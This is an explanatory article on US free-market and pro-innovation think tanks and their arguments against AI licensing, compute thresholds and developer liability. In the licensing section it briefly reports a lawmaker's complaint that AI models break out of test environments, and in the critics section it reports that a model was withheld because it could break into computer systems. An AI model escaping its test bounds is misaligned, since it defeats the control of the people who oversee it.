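# Pro-innovation and deregulatory think tanks in US AI policy

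## The organizations and the policy background

Think tanks research public questions and try to persuade lawmakers and officials of their answers. In the United States, they supply many of the arguments behind technology law, and sometimes the draft text. Eight matter most to the case that artificial intelligence should mostly develop without prior permission from government: the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center, the R Street Institute, the Abundance Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Journalists and opponents often call all eight "pro-innovation" or "deregulatory", but "deregulatory" fits IFP and ITIF poorly because they want government to spend and build more than it does now.

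### Think tanks and their neighbors

US law has no separate category for think tanks, and most American ones are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, they may not take part in election campaigns at all, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for Congress.

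Urging legislators to pass or kill a bill counts as lobbying, and so does urging the public to press them. Nonpartisan research generally does not count, nor does testimony that a legislature has officially requested. Contacting executive agencies about matters other than legislation does not count either, which is important in AI because presidents have made most of the federal policy so far. Two examples from the Abundance Institute are typical of the work these think tanks do. *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilson and Smith 2025) was advice to the Trump administration in March 2025 on a plan it was then writing. In June 2026, Chilson (2026) gave a House subcommittee written testimony on a group of technology bills, including a draft Open-Source AI Leadership Act.

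For most charities, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides case by case whether lobbying is "substantial". A charity can choose a numerical test instead. It can then spend tax-free on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, with a cap of $1 million a year. A think tank that spends $10 million a year could spend up to $650,000 on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million or more reaches the cap. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that under 2% of eligible charities had chosen the numerical test.

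A trade association, usually a 501(c)(6) organization, represents its member companies. It can lobby without limit and take part in political campaigns as long as they are not its main activity. A think tank has no members to answer to and claims editorial independence, but technology companies fund several of the eight, which makes the distinction less clear.

A 501(c)(4) group has the same freedom to lobby but exists to promote "social welfare" rather than an industry's interests. It too may do some campaign work, but under the IRS's *Political Activity and Social Welfare* guidance this cannot be its primary activity. Charities often set up an affiliated 501(c)(4). For example, according to its *About* page, the Foundation for American Innovation does research and education, while a separate legal entity, FAI Action, lobbies for legislation.

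Super PACs, which exist to win elections, appeared in 2010 after two court rulings removed limits on independent political spending. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, individuals, companies and unions may give them any amount, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give. A super PAC can buy unlimited advertising for or against a candidate but cannot give the candidate money or coordinate its advertising with the campaign. It must also name its donors publicly, which the other three kinds of organization generally need not do. But the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the named donor may be another organization, whose own funders stay unknown.

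### The eight organizations

Cato, Mercatus, R Street and the Abundance Institute are libertarian or free-market organizations. All four start from permissionless innovation, the principle that new technologies should be allowed by default and that government should act on harms once they are shown. Cato is the oldest, and its *About Cato* page dates its work to 1977 and lists its aims as individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace. Mercatus is a research center at George Mason University in Virginia. Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, started R Street in 2012. Its *About R Street* page pairs free markets with "limited, effective government", a phrase slightly more favorable to government than most libertarians would choose.

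The Abundance Institute, in Salt Lake City, was founded in 2024 by Chris Koopman, who had earlier helped start a research center at Utah State University. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* describes a team of 12 that sees the open, lightly regulated early World Wide Web as the model for AI.

People move easily among these four organizations. Adam Thierer, R Street's main writer on AI, spent 12 years at Mercatus and also worked at Cato, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal network. Thierer also writes with Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy.

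The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) belongs to a younger, technology-minded right that wants engineers and officials to work closely together. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became the Lincoln Network, and took its present name in 2023. Its writers accept more government than the libertarians do. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) lists an article in *The Economist* by Dean Ball, then a senior fellow at FAI, titled "No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch". In the same quarter, Ball, FAI's president Zach Graves and a colleague led an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, because AI could help people without expert training obtain biological weapons. Ball had also worked at another think tank covered here, the Mercatus Center, whose *Dean W. Ball* page lists him as a former research fellow.

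The Institute for Progress (IFP) grew out of the "progress" movement, whose members ask why science, construction and productivity have slowed and what would speed them up. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney announced it in *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022). They argued that regulation can hold progress back, with nuclear power as one example, and that public money can speed it up, as it did for mRNA vaccines. They planned to start with the organization of science, skilled immigration and defense against pandemics, but not AI. The essay borrows a test for choosing causes from effective altruism, the movement that also produced many AI safety organizations. It gives IFP's mission as speeding up progress "while safeguarding humanity's future", wording that the libertarian groups on this list would not have used.

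ITIF and AEI are the field's establishment organizations. ITIF judges policy by its effect on innovation and national competitiveness. The ITIF statement of principles rejects both romanticizing free markets and anti-corporate populism in favor of "limited, but smart state action". ITIF (2026) announced on May 4, 2026 that Daniel Castro had succeeded its founder, Robert Atkinson, as president. AEI is a conservative institute that covers far more than technology. Its technology center places itself in a center-right tradition on the American Enterprise Institute's *About Us* page and says it wants to avoid "populism and doomerism".

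| Organization | Founded | Base | Tradition | Leading voices on AI, 2026 | Typical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | 1977 | Washington | Libertarian | Jennifer Huddleston | Existing law first; few or no AI-specific rules |
| Mercatus Center | 1980 | Arlington, Virginia | Free-market economics | Tyler Cowen | Against licensing; cautious, incremental rules |
| R Street Institute | 2012 | Washington | Classical liberal | Adam Thierer | A fixed pause on new AI regulation; one national framework |
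| Abundance Institute | 2024 | Salt Lake City | Free-market, technology-optimist | Neil Chilson, Kevin Frazier | Right-to-compute laws; regulatory sandboxes |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 2014; refounded 2023 | Washington | Technology-minded right | Samuel Hammond, Tim Hwang, Dean Ball (non-resident) | Light federal rules; voluntary model testing; tight chip controls |
| Institute for Progress | 2022 | Washington | Progress movement | Alec Stapp, Caleb Watney | Faster building, more skilled immigration, public investment in security |
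| ITIF | 2006 | Washington | Competitiveness and innovation economics | Daniel Castro | Light rules plus public support for AI adoption |
| American Enterprise Institute | 1938 | Washington | Center-right, free enterprise | Will Rinehart | No house line; wary of broad new regulation |

The grouping is a convenience, and members of the same group often disagree. ITIF runs a center that promotes national industrial strategy, while AEI exists to strengthen free enterprise. Colleagues at the same think tank disagree too. FAI's "open voice" policy lets staff contradict one another in public, and FAI generally takes no institutional positions. AEI takes none either, according to Devex's profile *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*, and Chilson and Smith's 2025 comment opens with a note that it does not necessarily reflect the Abundance Institute's views. A phrase like "FAI supports" therefore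 usually means that one or two of its writers support something.

### Four terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The set of frontier models changes every few months, which makes it hard to define in law. Drafters have often used a compute threshold instead, which imposes legal duties on developers that train a model with more than a set number of calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 1047 both used a threshold of 10^26 calculations.

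*Prior regulation* means rules that a developer must meet before releasing a product. The standard American example is drug approval, in which a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. Critics of AI licensing therefore speak of an "FDA for AI". The alternative is after-the-fact enforcement, in which courts or agencies impose damages and penalties if a product does harm once it is on sale. Fraud and product liability law already work this way, and they apply to companies that use AI as they do to others.

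*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can replace state rules with a federal standard, or it can bar states from regulating a subject and set no standard of its own. A president cannot do either simply by signing an order, but the executive branch can argue in court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. In 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, this was the first time the department had moved to strike down a state AI law.

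*Export controls* are federal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI they mainly cover advanced chips bound for China, but also the machines that make chips, since a country that has them can produce its own. An American Enterprise Institute report on "the lithography loophole" estimates that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can almost certainly produce millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. Export controls divide the eight organizations more sharply than most subjects do, because the goal of open markets conflicts with the goal of staying ahead of China.

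### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The titles and dates of the Trump administration's orders come from its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm.
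- January 20, 2025: Donald Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order the same day; an order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" follows on January 23.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, built around innovation, infrastructure and international policy.
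- December 11, 2025: Trump signs "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI", which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", under which developers may volunteer frontier models for government review up to 30 days before release.
- November 3, 2026: The Democrats win the midterm elections.

Congress came close to passing a statute only once in those three years. The House passed an early version of the moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate removed it. Republicans tried again that November through the annual defense bill, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) recounts. The remaining policy is mostly executive orders, which a later president can cancel as quickly as Trump canceled Biden's.

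Two weeks after the midterms, the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF center, published Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, which describes two possible majorities in Congress. One would join progressive Democrats with populist Republicans, and Castro expects it to favor halts on data center construction, pauses in AI development and heavy taxes on AI companies. The other would join "pragmatic" members of both parties around faster adoption of AI, with some safeguards. Castro is a party to this dispute, and the pragmatic program is largely ITIF's own. That program is not purely deregulatory, since it includes more federal money for AI safety research and support for the Commerce Department's AI standards center. The standards center began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump, and by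 November 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

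## The case for permissionless innovation

The free-market organizations apply to AI an argument that Adam Thierer first made about the internet. Mercatus published his book on it, *Permissionless Innovation*, in 2014 and an expanded edition in 2016. The expanded edition (Thierer 2016) begins with the "permission question" of whether inventors must get officials' approval before they release something new. Thierer thinks they should not have to, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

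The opposing view is the precautionary principle, under which a technology stays restricted until its developers show that it is safe. Both sides accept that some inventions do harm, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thierer puts it on whoever wants the restriction. He adds that this is "not an absolutist position" and that government will sometimes have to act first.

The precautionary principle has milder forms than the one Thierer usually attacks. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes a hard version from the European Union's. The hard version would block every revolutionary technology because all of them carry some risk, while the EU's version has regulators weigh the costs of a rule against the costs of having none. The hard version does have supporters. *Getting AI Innovation Culture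 Right* (Thierer 2023), a paper for R Street, cites law professors who have proposed "unlawfulness by default" for many AI systems.

### Four premises

Thierer's first premise is that officials cannot know what people will do with a new technology. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPANET, the government network that preceded the internet, was illegal and antisocial. Thierer supposes that the people behind this rule meant well but could not imagine online commerce. Experts outside government also guess badly. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Thierer also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that people learn what is safe by trying things. If people had to know the outcome before acting, they could not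 act at all, and existing hazards would remain. Thierer's later proposal for a learning-period moratorium on AI regulation rests on the same idea.

But developers lack knowledge too, since an AI system may have abilities that its makers do not know about at first, as Winter and Bullock note. If the uses are unforeseeable, some of the harms are too, so the choice depends on which kind of mistake is worse.

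The second premise is that forgone inventions are a real loss that nobody sees. Thierer borrows this from the 19th-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who complained that people judge a policy by its visible effects and ignore the rest. Radio spectrum is one of Thierer's better examples. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auction spectrum instead of assigning it, and people at the hearing laughed at him. The FCC began auctions in the 1990s. Thierer concedes that no one can say how much earlier good wireless service would have arrived, but he thinks the delay prevented decades of investment.

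Medical regulation can also have hidden costs. In 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information from its $99 genetic test, and Thierer quotes a venture capitalist who avoids any business plan that needs FDA approval. Treatments that such investors never funded don't appear in any statistics. This argument matters more for AI because the benefits at risk may be large. Thierer (2024) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 that AI could raise productivity across the economy and improve health. But the disasters that rules prevent are as invisible as the inventions they prevent, so Bastiat's point is a reason to look for the hidden costs of both having rules and not having them.

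Third, Thierer argues that compliance favors incumbents. In the 1950s, the FCC's licensing decisions held back DuMont, which was trying to build a national television network, and viewers waited about 30 years for a fourth network, Fox. Thierer recounts that broadcasters later lobbied against cable, satellite television and satellite radio. In testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer (2025) asked members to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage trying to build an AI application. Legislators had by then introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months.

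Most bills never become law, so that number overstates the burden. The history also concerns licenses that limited how many companies could compete, a much stronger barrier than a duty to publish a safety plan. The dorm-room entrepreneur is a poor example against bills like California's SB 1047, which applied to developers of the largest models. The premise is more convincing for the many state bills that would reach any business using an algorithm.

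The last premise is that existing law can remedy most harms. It rests mainly on four legal tools. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. Consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission pursue unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about what an AI product can do. Civil rights law forbids discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, whether a manager or an algorithm makes the decision. Recall powers let safety agencies remove defective products, such as cars, from use or sale. In testimony to a House oversight subcommittee in March 2024, Thierer (2024) named all four and counted 436 federal departments and 2.2 million civilian employees already available to enforce the law. He wanted Congress to give existing enforcement a chance before creating an AI regulator.

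This argument is strong for a biased hiring tool or a faulty driverless car. But it holds only if someone can identify the victim, trace the injury to a product and find a defendant with enough money to pay. A recall also works only if the maker can take the product back.

### The internet as evidence

Thierer's main historical evidence is the commercial internet. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a short statement of how the government would treat online business. It had five principles, which Thierer wants Congress to adopt again for AI:

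- The private sector should lead, and industry should regulate itself where possible.
- Governments should not impose new and unnecessary rules on online business.
- Where government has to be involved, it should provide a legal environment that is predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
- Governments should recognize that the internet is decentralized and that its users have governed it from the bottom up.
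- The rules for electronic commerce should be consistent around the world.

The *Framework* was one of several federal decisions about the internet. The administration had already opened the internet to private commerce. Congress barely mentioned the internet in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 outside Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In 1998, Congress barred discriminatory taxes on the internet.

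Thierer describes computing and the internet as "born free". Cable, satellite and wireless companies were regulated from the start, while Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no license to sell a computer or a program. In 2021 the digital economy produced $2.41 trillion of value, or 10.3% of US output. In the 2024 testimony, Thierer compares the US with Europe, which chose stricter rules. He says 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American, and he finds it hard to name any that are European.

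Comparing the American and European economies cannot show how much of this light regulation caused, because they differ in other ways too. In a 2021 op-ed for The Hill, Thierer himself also credited openness to skilled immigrants and a deep venture capital market, although he thought investors came partly because of the light regulation and immigration. Public money also contributed, since the government paid for ARPANET. American start-ups also had a huge home market with one main language, while European ones had to cross borders to reach as many customers.

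The dates make it harder to credit the *Framework* itself for American companies' success. Apple and Microsoft were two decades old when it appeared, and Amazon and eBay had been trading since 1995. It was also a statement of policy, not a statute. The dates don't undermine the broader claim that American companies benefited from not having to ask permission, but they suggest the document mostly described a freedom companies already had.

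Section 230 raises a different problem for Thierer's argument, because it helped online platforms by shielding them from the tort suits that his fourth premise relies on. He calls it the lynchpin of their growth, and he is probably right that it mattered a great deal. But since the internet grew with few new rules and an exemption from some existing law, its success is weak evidence about whether ordinary liability law is enough to control a new technology.

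China also complicates the case for permissionless innovation. In a statement submitted for an April 2025 House hearing about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Thierer (2025) used the heading "China Has Caught Up" and admitted he was stunned. The Chinese government censors and directs its technology companies far more than any Western government does. DeepSeek's success shows that a country can build very good AI without permissionless innovation, though it does not show that state control helps.

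The internet case still supports a weaker conclusion, that governments do badly when they regulate a technology before they understand it. Thierer's critics accept this. Winter and Bullock think Washington's hands-off treatment of the early internet has aged better than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made obsolete. They also agree with him that excessive regulation of nuclear power did great damage, because nuclear plants could have prevented deaths from air pollution. Whether the lesson applies to AI depends on the kind of harm. Most of the internet's early failures, such as fraudulent sales or bad products, were small enough for courts and customers to deal with one at a time.

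### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why the kind of harm is so important. Suppose that a rule costs C a year, counting both compliance and lost inventions. Without the rule, a harm of size H has a yearly probability p, and courts and agencies can repair a share r of it afterwards. If the rule prevents the harm completely, it is worth having when

p × H × (1 − r) > C

The numbers in this table are invented. The unit could be billions of dollars.

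| Kind of harm | C | H | r | The rule is worth having if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, mostly repairable | 10 | 200 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Moderate, irreparable | 10 | 200 | 0 | 5% |
| Very large, irreparable | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

In the first row, the law repairs 80% of the harm and leaves 40 unrepaired. A rule that costs 10 is therefore worth its cost only if the harm has more than a 25% chance of happening each year, and few products are that dangerous.

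All four of Thierer's premises fit this formula. Forgone inventions and protected incumbents make C larger than it looks, and good existing law makes r larger. The premise about ignorance implies that an official's estimate of p or H deserves little trust.

These points make a good case for waiting when the harm is moderate and repairable. But in the last row, an opponent of the rule has to believe that the yearly chance of disaster is below one in a thousand, and the ignorance Thierer attributes to officials makes it hard for anyone to be confident of that. The main objection to permissionless innovation is therefore the risk of very large, irreversible harm. Someone can accept everything Thierer says about drones, genetic tests and television networks and still reject his default for the most capable AI models.

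But the formula leaves out the fact that rules often fail, which helps Thierer's case. If the rule in the last row would prevent only a tenth of the expected harm, p has to exceed 1% rather than 0.1%. A rule may also create new dangers, which raise C. Most of Thierer's writing on human extinction concerns these two possibilities.

### Thierer on catastrophe

Thierer has always allowed an exception to permissionless innovation. In the 2016 edition, he accepts some precaution where a technology threatens "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm, and he adds in an accompanying table that the harm should be highly probable. His examples are uranium and bazookas, whose ownership he thinks governments are right to restrict. Even in such cases, he wants a benefit-cost analysis first.

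Seven years later, Thierer applied the exception to AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He repeats the list with an "or" in it, so harms with only some of these features might qualify. He says that autonomous weapons and pervasive police use of facial recognition may require some precautionary regulation.

Two of his conditions fit badly with the calculation above. A rule can be worthwhile even against an improbable harm if that harm is large enough and irreversible, so requiring harm to be "highly probable" excludes the cases that worry AI safety researchers. Requiring it to be "immediate" also excludes dangers from models that do not exist yet, and once such a danger becomes immediate, it may be too late to write a rule.

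The 2023 paper is mainly a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people cannot handle extinction risks by trial and error because no one would be left to learn from the error. Thierer treats Bostrom's work as the most important on the subject, but argues that even if trial and error fails as a default, the precautionary principle does not automatically replace it, because precaution must also work in practice and be less dangerous than the risk it is meant to prevent.

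Thierer doubts that it would work. He argues that governments will not agree to stop building a technology that their rivals want, and in 2023 they were spending heavily on computing power. Britain, for example, had just promised £900 million for AI research computing and a new supercomputer. Treaties also fail, as when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built them on a massive scale. Nuclear controls have had more success, but Thierer suspects that this is partly because bombs are expensive to make, and he argues that software has no such material cost.

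That last argument has weakened. He cited a claim that people could do AI research at home on consumer hardware. This was true of much research but not of frontier models, which need very large numbers of advanced chips. US export controls are already based on the assumption that a government can restrict who gets those chips. His point about rival governments is harder to answer.

Thierer also argues that controls could be worse than the risk. Bostrom's options included surveillance strong enough to catch anyone preparing a catastrophe. Thierer answers that a system able to watch all research everywhere would be a tool for repression and would discourage research that could protect people from pandemics and other dangers. He quotes another writer's remark that global totalitarianism "is its own existential risk". In September 2023 he sat on a webinar panel with Dan Hendrycks, who directs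 the Center for AI Safety (Brookings, 2023). In a blog post about the discussion, Thierer said that policymakers were about to replace a hypothetical risk from AI with a real one, authoritarian control over computing and science.

This is a good argument against worldwide surveillance. It is much weaker against smaller measures, such as requiring a few companies to test their models, and most American proposals are of this kind. Thierer sees more merit in some of Bostrom's other ideas, including limits on access to dangerous materials and more careful risk assessment, at least for autonomous weapons. For AI in general, he recommends constant communication between governments, voluntary standards, audits and perhaps an international body that would promote good practice but have no power to compel it.

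He ends with the precedent of Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life might end before the close of the century unless the world united under a single government. No such government appeared, and people survived. But surviving once is weak evidence that the disaster was unlikely, and no one left nuclear weapons to permissionless innovation in those years.

### The critics' reply

Winter and Bullock name Thierer as the representative of the view that government should let the market handle AI. They mainly object that people who hold this view tacitly expect AI to stop well short of transforming society. They argue that someone who expected AI to have the military importance of nuclear fission would not propose to leave it unregulated, just as nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little unfair to Thierer, who accepts controls on uranium. But their underlying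 point still holds, because he would wait for proof that AI belongs in the same category, and they think waiting has its own downside, since governments take years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write workable legal powers.

Their essay calls the hard precautionary principle bad policy. They doubt that limits on AI in democracies would reduce the danger if authoritarian states carried on, and they add that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the possible benefits could be as vast as the possible losses. They want government to spend almost any amount of money on expertise, information and flexible legal authority now, and to regulate later if it has to. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and developers very little. In the terms of the worked example, this keeps C small while officials learn more about p.

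A follower of Thierer could reply that agencies with new powers tend to use them. Winter and Bullock themselves observe that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. The plan depends on officials building the capacity to regulate and then holding back, and Thierer's history of the FCC gives some reason to doubt that they would.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and declined to release it generally because it could break into computer systems. The decision arguably supports Thierer, who had written that developers are often the first to spot new risks and can act on them without a law. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, draws the opposite conclusion because the next company to build such a model may decide to release it, perhaps with open weights, which would then be "beyond anyone's power to withdraw". No agency could recall that model,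 and much of the damage would be almost impossible to reverse.

Mythos also divided writers who usually agree about regulation. Dean Ball's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) cited the model as a reason to give up pure laissez-faire. A few weeks later, Pethokoukis's *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026) granted that Mythos had changed the political debate but insisted that it "didn't change the right answer".

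## Objections to licensing, compute thresholds and developer liability

In June 2024, Thierer asked Congress to rule out new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes for a fixed period. Legislators have kept proposing all three, usually with a compute threshold to determine which developers are covered. The free-market think tanks object to each design for a different reason, and some of their objections are much better than others.

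### Licensing

Licensing is a form of prior regulation in which a regulator must approve each model before release and can refuse or attach conditions.

The argument that rules protect incumbents applies here because a review costs about the same whatever the applicant's size. In September 2025, Thierer (2025) reminded a House Judiciary subcommittee that Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government reform, had said "paperwork favors the powerful". A $10 million review would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue, but it could put a start-up that had raised $30 million out of business.

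Opponents of licensing also worry about capture, in which the regulated companies come to steer the regulator. Large developers have the staff to help write the tests, and they can comply with rules that would stop a smaller rival. Thierer and Neil Chilson, now at the Abundance Institute, argued against licensing in a 2023 essay for the Federalist Society, soon after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* also warns that a licensing regime could become a "competitive moat" for incumbents.

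The Cato Institute's main concern is political discretion. In July, it argued that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that the government of the day dislikes (Cato Institute, 2026). It thinks the danger is greater for AI than for medicines because people use AI to express opinions.

Supporters have a good answer to the objection about new entrants, provided that the law covers only frontier models. Training one already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a review adds little to the price of entry. On regulatory capture, they can point out that the companies already control the rules. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complains that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a September 2026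 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports, asked for binding standards set by government and mandatory independent evaluations.

The objection about political discretion is harder to answer. Clear criteria, deadlines and appeals to a court would limit that discretion, but officials would still judge whether a model is too dangerous. However, the government may restrict models even without a licensing system. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, and the Cato Institute concluded that a predictable, light law would be better for innovation than such improvised decisions. Cato had a disclosure law in mind, but its reasoning also suggests that a license with published criteria would be better than unlimited discretion.

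#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before release. Private auditors called independent verification organizations would do the testing.

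The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Don Beyer, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities.

Cato's reasoning supports MONITOR's use of private testers. Cato analyzed an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, and valued outside auditors as a check on officials who might invent a safety problem to block a company they disliked. It also worried that companies could capture the system for licensing auditors. Auditors also have a reason to please developers who choose and pay them, as developers would under that draft. Under MONITOR, though, the government makes the final decision, so a favorable audit would make a politically motivated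 refusal more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

The SAFE AI Act is more vulnerable to this objection because the same government would write the standards, run the tests and decide on release. Its emergency power is easier to defend. Jacobs describes it as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", which is close to the exception Thierer himself allows. Standing limits on capability growth go far beyond that exception. They would also apply to a company's internal work, before any customer has used anything.

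Both bills depend on whether the regulator can hire enough capable people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a milder proposal, in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but developers may go ahead if it misses a deadline. That rule would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools. Without the deadline, a short-staffed agency would delay every release, which would hurt small companies most. Hashim and colleagues, who support the SAFE AI Act, object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

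### Compute thresholds

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training run. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust it.

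A model with 500 billion parameters therefore reaches the usual threshold after about 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

The main complaint about compute thresholds is that compute tracks risk poorly because algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using an eighth of the compute, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the new model.

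DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations under the formula. That is a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 was the base for the reasoning model that alarmed Washington in early 2025. The formula also leaves out the compute that a model uses after training, when it works through a problem at length. A threshold can also catch harmless models, since a large training run doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous one.

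Supporters reply that a developer can calculate training compute in advance. It chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before it starts, so it knows whether the law will apply, and its spending on chips makes a large run hard to hide. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and the results depend on the testers' skill. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger.

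The harm from these errors depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, it would trigger mandatory federal testing, partly to give Congress data for later decisions. The developer of a harmless model caught by that bill would lose time and money, but a ban on models above the threshold would do far more damage.

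Legislators could let an agency lower the threshold as algorithms improve. But the law would then gradually reach smaller companies and perhaps universities, and sparing them was a large part of the threshold's appeal. A second test based on revenue would protect them but would miss a small company with a dangerous model. No single number can measure both danger and ability to pay, and this weakness is a reason to use thresholds to trigger testing and reporting requirements more than prohibitions.

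### SB 1047 and liability

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have tested all these arguments at once. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Later duties included yearly outside audits and reporting safety incidents within 72 hours.

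The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, but it did not require an agency to approve models in advance. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In addition to damages, civil penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

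Modified open-weight models were the most difficult case. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of the new version. Otherwise, the original developer's duty to take reasonable care extended to the modified copy. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled.

Critics such as Dean Ball, then at Mercatus, thought developer liability would discourage companies from releasing open weights at all, since they can't foresee what strangers will do with them. There was also no established practice to show what reasonable care meant, so developers would have had to guess and then find out in court whether they were right. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that safety rules for AI models should be left to Congress. Thierer later supported the same view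 on the grounds that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have.

Wiener and other supporters of the bill replied that reasonable care is an ordinary legal standard, which does not make a developer liable for every misuse, and that the largest developers had already promised to test their models. They had a strong argument on open weights, because outsiders can cheaply strip the safeguards from a released model and the developer cannot take it back. A developer can reasonably be asked to consider predictable modifications before release, but the bill gave developers little idea of how much consideration would be enough.

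The think tanks' opposition to new liability is in tension with the rest of their case, which relies on courts to deal with harm after it occurs. AEI's article argues for lawsuits over licensing because each case reveals which designs and uses injure people, and industry standards can develop from the results. But Thierer, in a passage quoted in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, attacks a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn for "open-ended liability provisions" that he says would bring a wave of lawsuits.

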